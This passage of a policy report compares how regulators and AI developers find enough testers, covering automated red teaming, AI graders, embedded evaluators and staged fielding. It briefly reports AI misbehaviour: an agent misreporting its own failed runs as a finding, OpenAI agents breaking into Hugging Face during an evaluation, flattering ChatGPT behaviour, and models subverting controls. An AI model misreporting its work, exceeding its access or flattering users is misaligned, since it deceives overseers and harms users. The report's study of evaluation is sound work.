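NHTSA's investigations can take years. The agency began examining Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, and in April 2024 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. A shortage of staff may have contributed to the delay, but investigators also had to establish how far drivers' inattention was to blame and what the software should have done about it, and there was no agreed test for either.

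In a more recent and faster case, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis in October 2025 after one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December to update their software. Austin's school district reported further violations after an update meant to fix the fault. Waymo's strong record on injury crashes had not revealed the problem, because passing a school bus illegally rarely causes a crash. A fairly simple test before fielding might have found it, but no federal rule required one.

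Self-certification has two partial exceptions. States can require permits, and California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A vehicle that doesn't meet the federal standards, for example because it has no steering wheel, needs an exemption from NHTSA. General Motors applied for one for a Cruise shuttle in February 2022 and was still waiting for a decision when it shelved the vehicle in July 2024, although NHTSA barely delays other automated cars.

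The table compares the four systems.

| Sector | Gatekeeper before fielding | What was scarce | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the EU | Notified bodies | Assessors at first, then complete applications | New devices waited a year or more; older ones stayed on sale under extended deadlines |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The maker or a notified body, depending on the system | Agreed technical standards | The EU postponed the requirements, and sales can continue |
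| AI medical devices in the US | The FDA | Experienced reviewers, and clinical studies that the rules seldom require | Approvals rose, waits grew slightly, and companies reported less useful feedback |
| Automated cars in the US | None at federal level, unless the vehicle needs an exemption | Investigators, and tests of driving software | Most cars went on the road, and regulators dealt with faults afterwards |

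## Can automation, delegation or shared facilities make up the shortfall?

The FDA needs two to three years to train a new device reviewer, so regulators and companies want to get more testing out of the people they already have. Software can do part of the work, manufacturers or private firms can do another part, and testers can share equipment or keep testing after a system enters service. Each option saves one scarce resource but uses more of another.

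### Software that attacks and software that grades

In automated red teaming, one program sends the target an attack, a second rates how close the attack came to succeeding, and the first alters the most promising attempts and tries again, often thousands of times. In February 2026 UK AISI described such a technique that generates "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended models. These are attacks that work across many different requests. For the boat detector, the program would vary the haze, glare and hull patterns in a simulator.

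The search saves skilled attackers a lot of time, but it will exploit a flaw in the rating program as readily as a flaw in the target. If the rating program treats any long technical answer as dangerous, the search will produce long, harmless answers, and someone who knows chemistry will have to read them to recognize that they are harmless.

Grading takes even more human time than attacking. Grading 3,000 long answers at 20 minutes each would take one person about six months, so evaluators often give an AI model a marking guide and let it assign the scores.

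These graders are already close to human experts on some work. According to the unsigned research note *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an automated grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time on the quality of professional work, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent. The figures appear to come from OpenAI's GDPval study. But agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a person's. The grader, based on GPT-5, also agreed with the experts less often when it judged work by capable OpenAI models. It was therefore least reliable on the kind of model that OpenAI most needs to test.

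Researchers call a model's tendency to favor its own answers self-preference. Some of it may be deserved, since strong models often do give better answers. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

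*Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) reported that model judges became more accurate after researchers altered answers to disguise who wrote them, although some alterations didn't work. Using a grader from a different company is another precaution, but models trained on similar data may miss the same errors.

Designing a test is harder to automate than grading one. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the Epoch work in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set their token limits too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, and it reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. UK AISI's tests showed how easily a token limit can hide what a model can do. A human evaluator could make the same mistake in one test, and a colleague may correct it, but an automated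 evaluator could repeat it across a thousand tests.

Automation is more promising for routine tasks. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate this work.

Software can also help people review what AI agents did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest cyber range used 73 million tokens, which would take one person nearly two years of working days to read, although much of that is probably text the model processed repeatedly. Around October 2026 the institute introduced Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide which parts to investigate closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. Evaluators need that check because it is easy to believe a tidy summary of a long run even when it is wrong.

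Suppose an AI reader checks 3,000 transcripts, three of which contain cheating. If it flags all three, along with 1 percent of the honest runs, people would have to read about 33 transcripts instead of all 3,000.

Evaluators still need to know whether the AI reader missed any cheating. If they check 299 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find none, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 1 percent of the unflagged transcripts contain cheating, which could still be nearly 30 transcripts. It takes less work to plant 59 transcripts known to contain cheating. If the AI reader flags all of them, it probably misses fewer than one in 20, as long as the planted cheating resembles the real thing. Automation therefore replaces many hours of ordinary reading with fewer hours from experts who can write marking guides and invent convincing examples of cheating, and evaluators were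 already short of those experts.

### When the manufacturer's staff certify for the government

Aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers' staff for decades. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's current system, a company such as Boeing sets up a unit of its own employees who check designs, approve test plans and judge results on the government's behalf. The FAA chooses which decisions to delegate to the unit, but the company still pays and promotes the employees who make them.

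Delegation saves the government a lot of staff. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how the arrangement can fail. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Bad readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS was conventional software, so none of the special difficulties of testing machine learning applied.

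Investigators found that the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough to oversee it. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. An international panel of regulators reported in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented it as a complete system for evaluation. The FAA's office for Boeing had a few dozen staff to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority. More staff might have helped, but only if they had known which questions to ask about a system that looked minor in Boeing's documents.

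The House transportation committee also found problems with independence. Its 2020 report described an internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency.

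A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that delegation was sound and that ending it could make flying less safe, because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Congress kept delegation that year but gave the FAA a bigger role in choosing the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal to interfere with them.

Delegation seems to work best for settled tests. If everyone agrees on how to test whether a seat stays bolted down in a crash, a Boeing engineer can run the test and an FAA engineer can quickly check the result. MCAS, by contrast, was new, and the important question was whether its designers had assumed too much about how pilots would react.

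Most of the tests that matter for frontier AI are more like those for MCAS. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed AI rules modeled on the FAA. AI developers already do most of their own testing, as Boeing did, but American developers have no equivalent of the FAA that can withhold a certificate. A government that delegated testing to them could employ fewer testers, but some of those testers would need to understand the models about as well as the developers do. The Navy could likewise reasonably let a contractor run the boat detector over a standard set of footage, but a government tester should decide which sorties count as independent.

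### Outside evaluators with a desk at the company

A company can instead bring in outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

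OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Embedded assessments could give outsiders much better evidence than the voluntary tests they usually run just before a release, but the terms vary.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported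 that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter arrangement, in which staff from the nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior. OpenAI must approve the individual evaluators and any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused, so readers can see where the gaps are.

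These arrangements avoid one of Boeing's problems, because the evaluators' promotions don't depend on the developer. Transluce also accepts no compensation from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism, and OpenAI can end or narrow the arrangement.

Goodfire's role looks more like ordinary contract work. Mowshowitz notes that the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This may be very useful to OpenAI, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

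Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share alone would be $200 million a year, about two and a half times UK AISI's budget and enough to employ 800 people at $250,000 each. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. An Accenture unit whose main client was Anthropic would have trouble meeting that standard. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what the evaluators should see.

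Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR, a nonprofit, is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest. The criticism is fair, but strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, since the field is small and most of them have worked or lived alongside one another.

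All frontier developers could pay into a common fund, with a public body choosing each evaluator, to weaken the financial tie between them. Device makers' fees already help pay for FDA reviewers, and the makers don't choose the reviewer. A common fund would not address friendships between developers and evaluators, and the public body would still need enough evaluators to choose from.

### Federally funded research centers

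In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu that would use no money from developers. Liu suggested that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers to check the classified tests that the government uses for frontier models. These centers are private, usually nonprofit organizations that work mainly for a government sponsor. Liu named four candidates: MITRE's national security center, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

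The centers already have secure buildings, technical staff, and experience in AI and cybersecurity, which are among the hardest things to acquire quickly. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't rely on the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services.

But a center that is independent of developers may still depend on the government. The proposal is meant to catch mistakes by the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and the Pentagon would choose and pay the centers. The Pentagon can also end such work quickly, as it did in 2025 with all of the Institute for Defense Analyses' tasks for DOT&E. Multi-year contracts that the NSA could not cancel, or a center that also reported to Congress, would give the assessors more protection.

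Liu argues that the extra cost is manageable because the centers already have contracts and staff. But those staff presumably have other work to do, and Congress has in many years capped how much labor the Pentagon can buy from the centers. Assigning 20 of their best AI specialists to frontier models could leave 20 fewer for weapons such as the boat detector. The reviews would also take up part of the 30 days that the government gets with a model, unless the centers checked the test in advance. Checking tests in advance seems the best use of the centers, because one review could cover every model evaluated with that test.

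### Shared tools and pooled data

Shared tools spare each test team from writing its own software. The Pentagon's JATIC tools follow a common format, so a team can connect its detector and images once and then run several kinds of test. One tool might simulate haze or a shaking camera, another might search for small changes to an image that fool the model, and a third might look for duplicate or mislabeled images. For the boat detector, this could save months of programming.

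There is little evidence that test teams use shared tools. The CHEETAS tools have helped some testers move data faster, but there seems to be no public count of the programs that have used JATIC or the fielding decisions it informed. Free software still takes time to learn, and an evaluator who runs the haze tool without knowing whether the simulated haze resembles real haze may gain a false sense of security.

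Pooling test data should save even more, because range days cost much more than software. If five programs need footage of small boats, one set of 600 independent sorties could serve all of them, provided their cameras are similar enough. At ten sorties a day, that would take 60 days at sea instead of 300.

However, a test set becomes unreliable faster when developers share it. If ten developers each submit 20 versions of a model, all of them 95 percent accurate, the best of the 200 will typically score nearly 97 percent on 1,000 images by luck, and a buyer who chooses that version will think it makes over a third fewer errors than it does. Someone therefore has to manage the shared test data, and the Air Force's poorly organized data suggest that no one had that job in 2023.

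Civilian agencies have begun to share tests as well. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Experts wrote the questions, and people with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale has tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about two thirds correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a dangerous use.

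Scale keeps the questions from developers so that models can't be trained on them. A company executive told FedScoop that Scale could "easily" build more such tests in any field the government chose, while leaving the judgments and policy decisions to officials. The partnership began in February 2025, and the first test took about 20 months to appear. Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta, which builds AI models, bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. If CAISI has too few staff to check the questions and scoring, it will rely on Scale much as the FAA relied on Boeing.

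### Fielding in stages

Staged fielding gets some of the missing evidence from real use. The developer first releases the system to a few users, monitors the results, and expands the release only if they are good. Otherwise, the developer rolls the system back, usually to the previous version. The Navy could put the boat detector on one destroyer, keep a full lookout there, and record every disagreement between the detector and the lookouts before equipping the other four destroyers.

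This is sensible for faults that are fairly common, easy to notice and easy to undo. It is also cheap, because the users would have been at sea anyway. (The FDA's advance approval of changes to medical devices relies on a similar combination of limits and monitoring.)

Monitoring has to measure the right thing, though. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The company began rolling it back within days, which worked because it controlled every copy of the model. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers.

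A first stage without accidents also doesn't show that a larger stage will be safe. If a system has no accidents in 1,000 uses, its true accident rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a next stage of 10,000 uses would produce about 30 accidents. Smaller increases in use between stages help, but no sequence of stages can protect against an accident that must not happen even once.

Some failures therefore need to be found before a system is put into use. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, withdrawing it the next day is too late. The Navy also can't learn from use how often the detector misses attack boats, because attacks are rare and a patient enemy may wait until every destroyer relies on the detector.

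With frontier models, a limited release can also come too late to count as the first stage of fielding. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, and Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught this. For such models, fielding begins when the company's own staff start using them, so monitoring needs to begin then too.

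Staged fielding shifts some of the work from testers to whoever monitors the system, and some of the risk to people who never agreed to be part of a test. For example, the navy can tell the first destroyer's crew that the detector is on trial, but not the people in nearby fishing boats.

### How many evaluators would the Amodei plan need?

In November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would greatly increase the demand for evaluators. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes the main requirements:

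- A risk assessment each time a frontier model enters training or internal use, as well as at release.
- Tests by the government or licensed private evaluators, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Evaluators inside each company, modeled on the supervisors that governments place in banks.
- A wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
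- Limits on training or deploying models whose abilities have outgrown their safety and security measures.

The table gives a rough estimate of the staff this would take. It assumes three outside reviews of risk assessments per model, each taking four person-months, as the review of Google DeepMind's safety case did. It also assumes that each evaluator has one supporting employee, such as a security engineer or someone who builds tests. The low case has six embedded evaluators, the same number as METR's team at Anthropic. The other inputs are guesses.

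| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| New frontier models per company each year | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Embedded evaluators per company | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Person-months of testing per model | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Full-time evaluators needed | 39 | 136 | 440 |
| Total with support staff | 77 | 272 | 880 |
| Staff cost per year at $250,000 each | $19 million | $68 million | $220 million |

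In the middle case, the staff would cost less than UK AISI's annual budget and about a third of what Anthropic expects to invest each year alongside Accenture. Computing would cost extra. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, but finding 136 qualified evaluators could be. UK AISI took about three years to build a technical staff of about that size.

Enough people with the right skills probably exist, but many work for the companies they would have to check. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of its technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Making former employees wait before they could evaluate their old company would protect independence, but it would also shrink the pool of evaluators for a year or two.

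The waiting period would give evaluators more time than they usually have. METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research took just over seven weeks, which would fit within 60 days. The review of DeepMind's case took three months, which would only just fit within 90. Both reviews took longer than the 14-day wait that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted as an experiment.

With 24 new models a year, four to six would be in their waiting period at any time. Today a company can usually release a model even if outsiders have not finished testing it. Under a law that let evaluators block training or release, a shortage of evaluators would force companies to wait, and they would press the government to hire more evaluators or require less testing. Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal ones. If several states required their own tests and didn't accept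 one another's results, the estimates above would be too low.

Critics who want a stronger slowdown think the plan is far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a scenario in which AI goes through six more generations of rapid self-improvement. At 14 days each, the voluntary waits would total only 84 days. The proposed law would raise that to between 360 and 540 days, a substantial delay, but one that still wouldn't help if evaluators didn't know what to look for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the legal proposals but calls the standard Anthropic sets for itself "woefully inadequate".

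Others object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026) discussed Amodei's first essay on the subject in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should police itself at all and pointing out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. The rules could also protect that lead, because a 90-day wait and a dozen resident evaluators would burden a leading company less than a rival trying to catch up. Restricting the law to companies near the frontier spares small start-ups, but not the rivals most likely to overtake Anthropic.

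Much depends on who employs the evaluators. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic's June policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked each developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and asked governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they had funding. The November plan goes further by giving evaluators the power to say no. If Congress passed the requirement before anyone had trained and licensed the evaluators, the companies' existing partners would probably get most of the work.
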